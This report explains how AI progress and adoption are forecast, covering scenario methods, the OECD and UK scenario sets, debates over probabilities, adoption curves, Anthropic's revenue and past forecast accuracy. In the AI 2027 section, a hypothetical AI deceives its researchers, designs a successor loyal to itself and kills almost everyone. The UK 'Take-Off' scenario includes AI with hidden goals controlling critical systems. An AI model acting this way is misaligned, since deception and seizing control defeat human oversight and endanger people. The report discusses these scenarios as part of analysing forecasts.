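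Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that made no sense. Ruling out AI that is both highly capable and little used, for example, would eliminate eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. The office cut the list to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The last step was to write a narrative for each.

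Officials then test a policy by imagining carrying it out in each scenario. They look for where it would fail, who would gain or lose, and which changes would help in more than one scenario. They can also choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

Checking scenarios for consistency can rule out real possibilities. In the office's 2026 scenarios, people generally use AI more as it becomes more capable. The office concedes that laws, habits or restricted access could keep use low, but none of its five scenarios combines very capable AI with little use.

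### The OECD's four speeds of progress

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built its February 2026 scenarios around a single uncertainty, the speed of AI progress up to 2030. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts and extended METR's time horizon trend in four ways:

| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | 50% horizon on software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
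|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | It keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days | Steady growth in the power of computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Falling cost of DNA sequencing |

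The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so its days are 24 hours long. Its 24 days are therefore 576 hours of human work, or more than 14 working weeks.

The case for a stall rests partly on reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gained less from its greater size than expected. Reasoning skills that models learn from mathematics and code may also not carry over to other work. But a stall would require five years without a useful new method, which would be unlike the past. A slowdown is easier to defend, since each generation of GPT models used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and investors may not keep paying for such increases. However, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

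Continued progress is plausible if, as Epoch AI concluded, the inputs to AI can keep growing until 2030. The main doubt is whether developers can fix lasting weaknesses, such as AI's inability to keep learning after its release. As evidence that progress could accelerate, Hobbs and colleagues cite AI systems that had already found better algorithms for data centres, chip design and AI training. But trials of coding assistants had conflicting results. In one, developers completed tasks 26% faster, while in another, experienced developers became about 20% slower. Those trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier, so METR's later findings at Anthropic are better evidence on this point.

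The OECD also rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 roughly equal to human level. In late 2024, AI scored 2 or 3 on all of them. If progress stalls, those scores stay the same until 2030. If progress slows, language reaches 4 and most of the others reach 3. If it continues, six abilities reach 4. If it accelerates, seven reach 5, and the other two, which involve robots and physical objects, reach 4.

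The lower half of this range was soon out of date. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had probably passed the "stalled" level for 2030 before the OECD published its paper. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is close to the slowdown scenario's 48 hours for mid-2030. Even at seven months per doubling, models would reach 576 hours in early 2029. Progress could still stall, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for a plateau after rapid progress to 2027. But a stall would now leave AI far more capable than their scenario describes.

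The fastest scenario depends heavily on its 10% figure, the same one that titotal criticised in the AI Futures Project's first model. Hobbs and colleagues call the figure "relatively arbitrary" and calculate that the scenario would occur in 2027 at 30% and in 2034 at 3%.

### Five British scenarios on three capability paths

The Government Office for Science updated its scenarios in June 2026. It put them on three capability paths, two of which lead to more than one future:

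| Scenario | AI capability in 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, few job losses, and defences that contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Cheap, freely available models spread widely, and so does misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People supervise most work, the economy booms, and allies agree on safety standards |
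| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mass unemployment, an arms race, and AI with hidden goals in control of critical systems |

AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but a British worker would probably be much better off in the first, so a capability forecast alone isn't enough.

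The earlier scenarios treated job losses as part of how widely people used AI. The new ones separate the two, because companies can use AI heavily without replacing many workers. The office added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. It also merged an old scenario about unpredictable AI into Take-Off, whose security score fell from 4 to 1 on a five-point scale. Open Frontier's capability score fell from 3 to 1, so it now represents a slowdown.

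Slow Burn replaces a scenario called "AI Disappoints". Even in Slow Burn, AI is substantially more capable in 2030 than in 2026, so the British set has no scenario like the OECD's stall. An official worried about an early plateau would have to add a scenario for it. The scenarios also leave out any new action by the British government, because officials use them to test such action.

### *AI 2027*: one path with two endings

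*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, describes one future in great detail rather than contrasting several. The project wrote it by working forward a few months at a time and asking what would happen next. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. China steals one of its models, and the two countries race each other.

The story splits when researchers find evidence that OpenBrain's newest AI is deceiving them. In one ending, the company keeps using the AI because it fears losing to China. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down, brings in outside experts and builds models with reasoning that humans can read. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls the most powerful AI.

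The detail lets a reader see how theft increases the pressure to race, and how that pressure affects a decision about safety. But both endings share the same history until late 2027, so comparing them mainly shows the effects of one decision. They reveal little about a world in which progress stalls or companies hardly use the AI they have.

### Why detail makes a story seem more likely

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but often more convincing. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the more detailed story more likely the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would break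 off relations. The second group gave a higher figure, even though a break in relations for any reason must be at least as likely as a break plus an invasion.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Steps in a good scenario are seldom independent, because earlier ones help cause later ones. If the first step in a ten-step scenario has an 80% chance and each later step has a 95% chance given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. A critic who multiplies ten probabilities as if the steps were independent may therefore greatly underestimate the scenario's probability.

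An outcome can also be more likely than any one scenario that leads to it. Suppose the ten-step path has an 11% chance and five other paths, each with a 5% chance, lead to the same outcome. If at most one of these paths can happen, the outcome has a 36% chance. Showing that China probably won't steal a particular model is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will automate research.

### The most likely year and the median year

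The year in the title *AI 2027* was roughly its authors' mode, the single most likely year for the events it describes. Many readers mistook it for their median, the year by which they thought the events had an even chance of happening. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and his co-authors mostly expected the events later.

The two differ because an event can't happen in the past but may be decades away, so forecasts of dates usually have a long tail on the late side. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

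mode = median × e^(−σ²)

A hypothetical forecast made in April 2025 has a median wait of four years and a σ of 0.8. The median date is April 2029, but the mode is 2.1 years away, in May 2027. The most likely calendar year is 2027, with a 17% chance, yet the event has only a 32% chance of happening by the end of that year.

The format encouraged the mistake because a story needs a date for every event. *AI 2027* had only one timeline before it branched, so readers saw no slower version to compare it with. If an author's median date was later than the scenario's, it could look like a retreat even when the author had held it all along. Printing the median beside the title would have helped.

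### The arguments over probabilities

Neither the OECD nor the UK Government Office for Science assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office argues that calculation can't remove deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the range of possible outcomes. Giving a figure such as 23% may also imply knowledge that nobody has. And planners who read that one scenario has a 60% chance may prepare only for that one, which defeats the purpose of writing several.

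There is also a technical objection to giving the scenarios probabilities, because those should add up to 100% only if exactly one scenario must happen. The British scenarios can overlap or follow one another, and neither set is presented as covering every possibility.

But readers will weigh the scenarios anyway. Britain's health department adapted the new set for its own planning and kept only the three with the most capable AI. It took high capability as given because it wanted to study how the health system would use such AI. That may be sensible, but it gives a slowdown no weight, and nobody has to defend that as a forecast. A reader who treats the scenarios as equally likely would give slow progress a 40% chance in the British set, and stalled or slow progress a 50% chance in the OECD's. Those figures depend only on how many scenarios of each kind each organisation wrote.

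Leaving out probabilities also makes extreme outcomes easy to ignore. The OECD's experts mostly expected performance in line with its two middle scenarios, although some thought superintelligence plausible by 2030. A minister can't tell from this whether "plausible" means 1% or 20%, and the difference could decide whether a costly precaution is worthwhile. Taylor defended fan charts on similar grounds after the Bernanke review.

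On balance, scenarios should come with rough probabilities, but these should be attached to measurable outcomes rather than whole stories. For example, a forecaster could give a 20% chance that the leading time horizon in mid-2030 is below 200 hours, and use a slow scenario to illustrate what the world might look like in that case. The forecaster can divide the possible values into ranges that don't overlap, and someone can later check which range was right.

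### What LEAP's percentages mean

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to put numbers on scenarios through LEAP, its repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the public. In 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

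The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, described the 28% as the chance of slow progress. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) points out that the survey asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality.

One expert may be certain that progress will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another may see a 23% chance that progress is so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect no one to. Both would answer 23%, but only the second is giving the probability of rapid progress.

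The critique also argues that even the "slow" scenario describes extremely fast progress, to near human-level AI. Because the question asks for the best match, a panelist would have to choose "slow" even if progress stopped completely. The 28% therefore can't show how likely experts think a stall is.

An average also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation across all the survey's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. These answers also predate the fast progress of 2026. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked the panel when the rapid scenario would arrive. Asking for a date avoids the confusion over panel shares.

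### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Forecasters can also forecast the events that would lead to a scenario without giving the scenario a probability. The forecasting platform Metaculus tried this in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI would advance and whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete.

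Over two days, about 20 experts and professional forecasters listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario. They ranked these, looked for policies that could affect the top 20 or so, and turned them into forecasting questions. For example, they estimated a 51% or 68% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, depending on policy towards computer hardware. A policymaker can use that 17-point difference without knowing how likely any complete scenario is.

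The numbers were weak because only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. Detailed predictions can also be uneven in accuracy. One group's story had OpenAI developing GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was about right, but it kept China at least five years behind, when the gap in 2026 was more like six or seven months.

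A forecast can also be conditional on a scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. A police force can use this to judge how much its work depends on AI progress, but it still needs the probability of each scenario to set a budget.

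### A robust choice

Suppose a government has to decide how large an agency it needs to test AI models for danger. It can set up a small team, build a large agency now, or start with a small team that has the legal powers and reserve funding to expand quickly. The table shows invented losses, which include both the cost of the agency and the harm it fails to prevent:

| Option | Progress slows (30%) | Progress continues (50%) | Take-off (20%) | Average loss |
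|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | 2 | 1 | 20 | 5.1 |
| Large agency | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Expandable team | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.0 |

Continued progress is the most likely scenario, and the small team is the best option for it. But in a take-off, the small team loses 15 more than the best option. The expandable team isn't the best in any scenario, but its loss is always within 3 of the best option's, which makes it the robust choice. It also has the lowest average loss.

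A government can identify this option without precise probabilities. If the ratio between the probabilities of slow and continued progress stays the same, the expandable team has the lowest average loss whenever the chance of a take-off is between 12% and 56%. Officials who can't agree whether that chance is 20% or 40% can still agree on what to do. If some of them think it is 5%, though, their disagreement affects the decision, and scenarios without probabilities would have hidden it.

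The result also depends on whether the team can expand in time. If recruiting and training new staff takes two years and a take-off takes one, the expandable team would do little better in a take-off than the small one.

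## How is deployment forecast?

Forecasters have to predict how much people will use AI separately from how capable it will be. Use often lags behind capability, but people can also adopt AI before it is good enough to help them much.

### Why use and capability diverge

Whether AI saves time depends on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes and checking AI's attempt takes c minutes. If the attempt is good with probability p, and the person redoes the task whenever it isn't, the expected time is c + (1 − p)T. That is less than T only if

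p > c/T

To break even on time, AI needs to succeed at an hour-long task only 17% of the time if checking its work takes ten minutes, but 83% of the time if checking takes 50 minutes. Programmers can often test code quickly, so they can use AI that fails a lot, while a lawyer who has to reread every cited case may gain nothing from a better model. This calculation leaves out the price of the AI and the damage from undetected errors.

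Companies also have to reorganise their work, which takes longer than buying a subscription. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small businesses used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the businesses surveyed had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they aren't typical.

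Regulators and AI companies can restrict use too. A hospital may need approval before it relies on a new system, and Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. A shortage of compute can also limit use. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, Anthropic warns that it may not be able to serve customers adequately if it can't get enough compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

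Use of AI can grow faster than its capability where it is cheap to try. Asianet Newsable's *AI Adoption Among Rural Small Business Owners Surges to 80 Percent* reports that in the Goldman Sachs survey, 73% of the businesses using AI paid nothing or less than $100 a month. Use could also keep growing for years after capability stops improving, as companies find more work for the models they already have.

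### Two models of adoption

Forecasters often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology at time t, K is the final share, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when use reaches half of K and grows fastest.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a more detailed model in 1969. It has two sources of new users:

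dN/dt = (p + qN/K)(K − N)

The last bracket is the share of eventual users who haven't adopted yet. The parameter p is the rate at which they adopt independently of existing users, and q measures how strongly existing users influence them. A law firm might buy AI because a salesperson called (p) or because its rivals already had it (q). With p at 0.03 and q at 0.4 a year, imitation becomes the larger source of new adoption once 7.5% of eventual users have adopted, and growth peaks after about six years. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with r equal to q.

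### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve is a sigmoid, so, like those fitted to time horizons, it is almost exponential at first. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in its formula is much larger than 1, which gives

N(t) ≈ K e^(−rt₀) · e^(rt)

The data determine the growth rate r and the product K e^(−rt₀), but not the ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ separately. For example, tripling the ceiling and moving the midpoint (ln 3)/r years later leaves the product unchanged.

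Suppose a survey finds that 1% of firms use a technology at first and 6% three years later. Curves with ceilings of 30% and 90% can both pass through those two points:

| Year | Use if the ceiling is 30% | Use if the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 19% | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | 76% |

The curves differ by less than 0.1 percentage points over the first three years, far less than the error in most surveys. They separate clearly only around year 5, when the lower curve reaches its midpoint. The Bass model is also hard to fit to early data, and it has an extra quantity to estimate.

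Epidemiologists face this problem when predicting the peak of an outbreak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched past cases well, but its 95% interval for future cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave the lockdown a 26% chance of bringing cases to a peak. Cases did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome doesn't show that 26% was too low.

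To see whether better data would help, Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on simulated cases with no errors or gaps. The possible futures still diverged quickly, because tiny differences in the fitted parameters grew exponentially. The team also found that a bend in the curve did not mean a peak was coming, since growth could settle at a slower exponential rate. Forecasters should be equally reluctant to infer a ceiling when AI adoption slows.

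For AI, the adoption ceiling K can also change. A firm that had no use for a 2023 chatbot may well want an agent that can do a day's work, so a better model can raise K while adoption is still under way.

### Measures that disagree

Estimates of how many organisations use AI in 2026 range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten:

| Measure | Result | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau survey, early October | 24.6% of firms | Any business use in the past two weeks |
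| Payments recorded by Ramp, September | 55.9% of firms in its data | Paying for an AI product that month |
| Goldman Sachs survey, August | 86% of former trainees | The business uses AI |
| McKinsey survey, May and June | Nearly 90% of respondents | Their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

The first figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census results. The Ramp and McKinsey figures come from Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of employers, most of which are small. Figures from Ramp, a financial software company, cover only businesses in its own transaction data. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

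Firm size explains part of the gap. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers, according to the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. This doesn't mean that 32% of workers used AI, because a firm counts as using AI even if only one person there does.

Counting users has a similar weakness, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. The share of work done with AI is much lower than the share of people who use it. About 5.7% of US work was AI-assisted at the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Revenue reflects how heavily customers use AI, but it also depends on prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters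 of 2026 by about $600 million.

### The Census question changed

In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census data showing that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had dropped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Large companies seemed to be giving up on AI. When Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, use among those firms had reached about 40%.

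Much of that increase came from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, including hiring and accounting. By February 2026, about 30% of large firms were answering yes. Joining the two series makes it look as if large firms' use of AI more than doubled in five months.

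No one can measure the effect of the new wording precisely, because the two questions never ran side by side. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* records that a government shutdown had also stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that one Census economist opposed the change because the Bureau would lose its record of growth since 2023. Forecasters can still compare growth within each series, but they can't use the jump between them as evidence of faster adoption.

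Even the old series may contain a false break. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two connected lines to it and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024. Poleg calls the result exploratory. The Census Bureau had switched to a new sample of businesses on 12 August, and if that sample included more AI users, fitting two connected lines could make a one-off jump look like faster growth.

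In the new series, use rose from 17.3% of all firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Growth was faster after April, at about 9.6 percentage points a year compared with 6.5 before, so the series does not yet indicate where use will level off.

The Bureau then changed the wording again, because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. The series often moves by half a point or more between surveys, so the new name had no obvious effect.

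### Revenue in Anthropic's prospectus

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, outsiders relied mostly on its "run rate", a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. A growing company's run rate can be much higher than the revenue it has earned. *An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye, puts Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 at $9 billion, while Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* gives its revenue for that year as $4.6 billion.

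American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, so the figures for 2023 to 2025 are the most reliable. The quarterly figures for 2026 normally don't need an audit. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year, consistent with press reports of a $65 billion run rate at the end of July.

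Accounting rules can also make two companies' revenues hard to add together. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider that keeps $20, one company might record $100 of revenue and another $80. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned that Anthropic recorded the full amount, which makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that subtract the provider's share.

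*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. A logistic curve can be fitted exactly to revenue in the first three quarters of 2026, as it has three unknowns, so the fit is no evidence that revenue will level off. The fitted curve would give $18.9 billion for the fourth quarter and a ceiling of about $19.5 billion a quarter, whereas continued growth of 47% would give $24.9 billion for the fourth quarter.

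The slowdown has other possible explanations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes it to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and expects growth to pick up again. A shortage of compute may also have held back sales, since Anthropic was paying much more for short-term compute than for its long-term supply. If so, the limit on sales will rise as new data centres open.

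Anthropic has committed to spending as if its growth will continue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Adoption models such as a Bass curve fitted to the number of customers would have missed most of Anthropic's revenue growth, because they count each customer only once. By September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and total quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. If the two figures cover comparable periods, those customers account for roughly three-quarters of current revenue.

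### How deployment forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low, including Anthropic's own. In mid-2025, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, reported the company's base case of about $2 billion for the year. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gave its projected run rate for 2026. Todd compares other forecasts with results:

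| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's base case for 2025 revenue | About $2 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Anthropic's run rate in 2026 | Up to about $26 billion | $47 billion by late May |
| Superforecasters on the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | About $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* on the largest AI company's run rate in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
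| LEAP experts on US work assisted by AI in 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Anthropic's unexpected growth affected four of these five forecasts, so they did not fail independently. Todd attributes his own early errors to uncertainty over whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026, more than twice July's figure, may instead have been too high.

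Revenue also didn't follow capability closely. *AI 2027* underestimated the leading company's revenue by more than 40%, although Lifland and colleagues found in August that events overall had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

LEAP asked experts about work hours, although Todd describes the results as a share of tasks. The prediction market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the experts' median forecasts as 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Growth from 5.7% at the end of 2025 to 18% five years later would be only 26% a year. The market's traders disagreed widely about 2030, giving a 15% chance to less than 10% of hours and a 20% chance to an outcome outside the listed ranges, which stopped at 50%. Only five people had traded, so the exact odds mean little, but a wide spread is reasonable because nobody knows how high the share could go.

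Businesses predicted their own AI use better. In the survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, their answers implied that 22% of firms would be using AI six months later. The actual share from May to July was between 20.6% and 21.8%. They were forecasting only six months ahead and knew their own plans, whereas Anthropic could not know how much more its customers would spend.

### The case for slow diffusion

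In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. They distinguish between inventing better AI, building products with it and getting people to use those products. Even if invention speeds up, companies still have to learn what AI is good for, redesign jobs and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake. They expect adoption to be especially slow in medicine and other fields where errors can be deadly.

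Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little when they replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that user counts exaggerate AI's importance, because many people who have tried it use it for only a little of their work.

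Spending in 2026 is evidence against the idea that companies will be slow to buy AI. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely grow by over 100% a year, yet OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year and Anthropic's grew faster. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year. But just five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

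Evidence on output supports Narayanan and Kapoor better. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had had no effect on their organisation's productivity or employment. In a PYMNTS survey, *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 44% of small businesses reported a mostly positive financial effect and 27% reported none so far. Businesses that often used AI were more likely to be growing, but this may be because successful businesses have more money and time to try it.

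Job losses have been limited too. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported no resulting change in their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some. But layoff counts may understate the effect on jobs because they leave out hires that companies decided not to make. PYMNTS found that small businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off.

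The lack of a large effect on the economy doesn't yet settle whether AI is spreading slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate of $100 billion equals about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of that money comes from abroad. Even if AI produced several times as much value as customers paid for it, the effect would be hard to find in national statistics. If this spending tripled every year, it would reach about 3% of GDP by mid-2028. If output and employment still showed little effect then, slow diffusion would be much easier to defend.

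Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect the effect on jobs to come gradually. Their median forecasts put US employment 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. One forecaster expects slow adoption to delay job losses, but warns that companies using AI heavily could force their competitors to catch up sooner.

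## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Forecasts of AI revenue in 2025 and 2026 were mostly too low. Forecasts of capability have a longer record, and the early ones were too optimistic. In 1958, AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would match people at every kind of work by 1985. The mathematician I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist before 2000. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects these and later examples, but it leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't show how often early forecasters were right.

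By 2021 the usual error had changed from overestimating progress to underestimating it. That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. Two of the four results they forecast fell outside their 90% confidence intervals. Progress was slower than they expected, though, on a test of how well image recognition resists deliberate tampering.

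The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that both groups also underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and on a reading test called QuALITY.

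### LEAP's panel and its first results

The institute runs its LEAP survey every month, according to Murphy and colleagues. The second round, *Wave 2* (2025), collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half came from economics or policy, so the "expert" median is not the view of people who build AI.

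Public data will settle some LEAP questions, such as those about benchmark scores. The panel itself will settle others by a later vote, such as whether artificial general intelligence exists. Many questions concern 2030 or 2040, so few have results yet. Three questions about the end of 2026 already allow a comparison. Most of the figures come from Todd, who sits on the panel and was scoring his own forecasts along with everyone else's:

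| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Panel | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts 14% | 23% | 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
| 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts were clearly too low. The best score on the benchmark's first three tiers had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025. The later score of 94% probably comes from the corrected version of the test, and the corrections may explain part of the rise.

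The result for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, is much less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, just after the survey closed. Experts had expected that score at the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out that this subset had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about 5% of the time. The question counts only the best score, and if ten equally good models tried independently, at least one would get five or more right about 39% of the time. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight out of 15 if he used the same subset, and luck can't easily explain a score that high.

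The panel forecast the 80% time horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026, starting from a record of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's median forecast but not the other two medians. Todd writes that the model reached the predicted level in April, probably because he uses the date it was announced. GPT-6 Astra has probably exceeded all three medians, since its 80% horizon would be 3.7 hours even if the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon were as low as Claude Opus 4.5's.

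The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, as in METR's original trend. At that rate, the 80% horizon would have reached eight hours in autumn 2027. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would manage tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups either expected progress to slow down or hadn't worked out what their short-term forecasts implied.

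### A survey that came close

Another group did much better over one year. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their medians with the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
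| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some forecasters answered after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The forecasts for those two tests were therefore less impressive than the first column suggests. Outside the benchmarks, the forecasters overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

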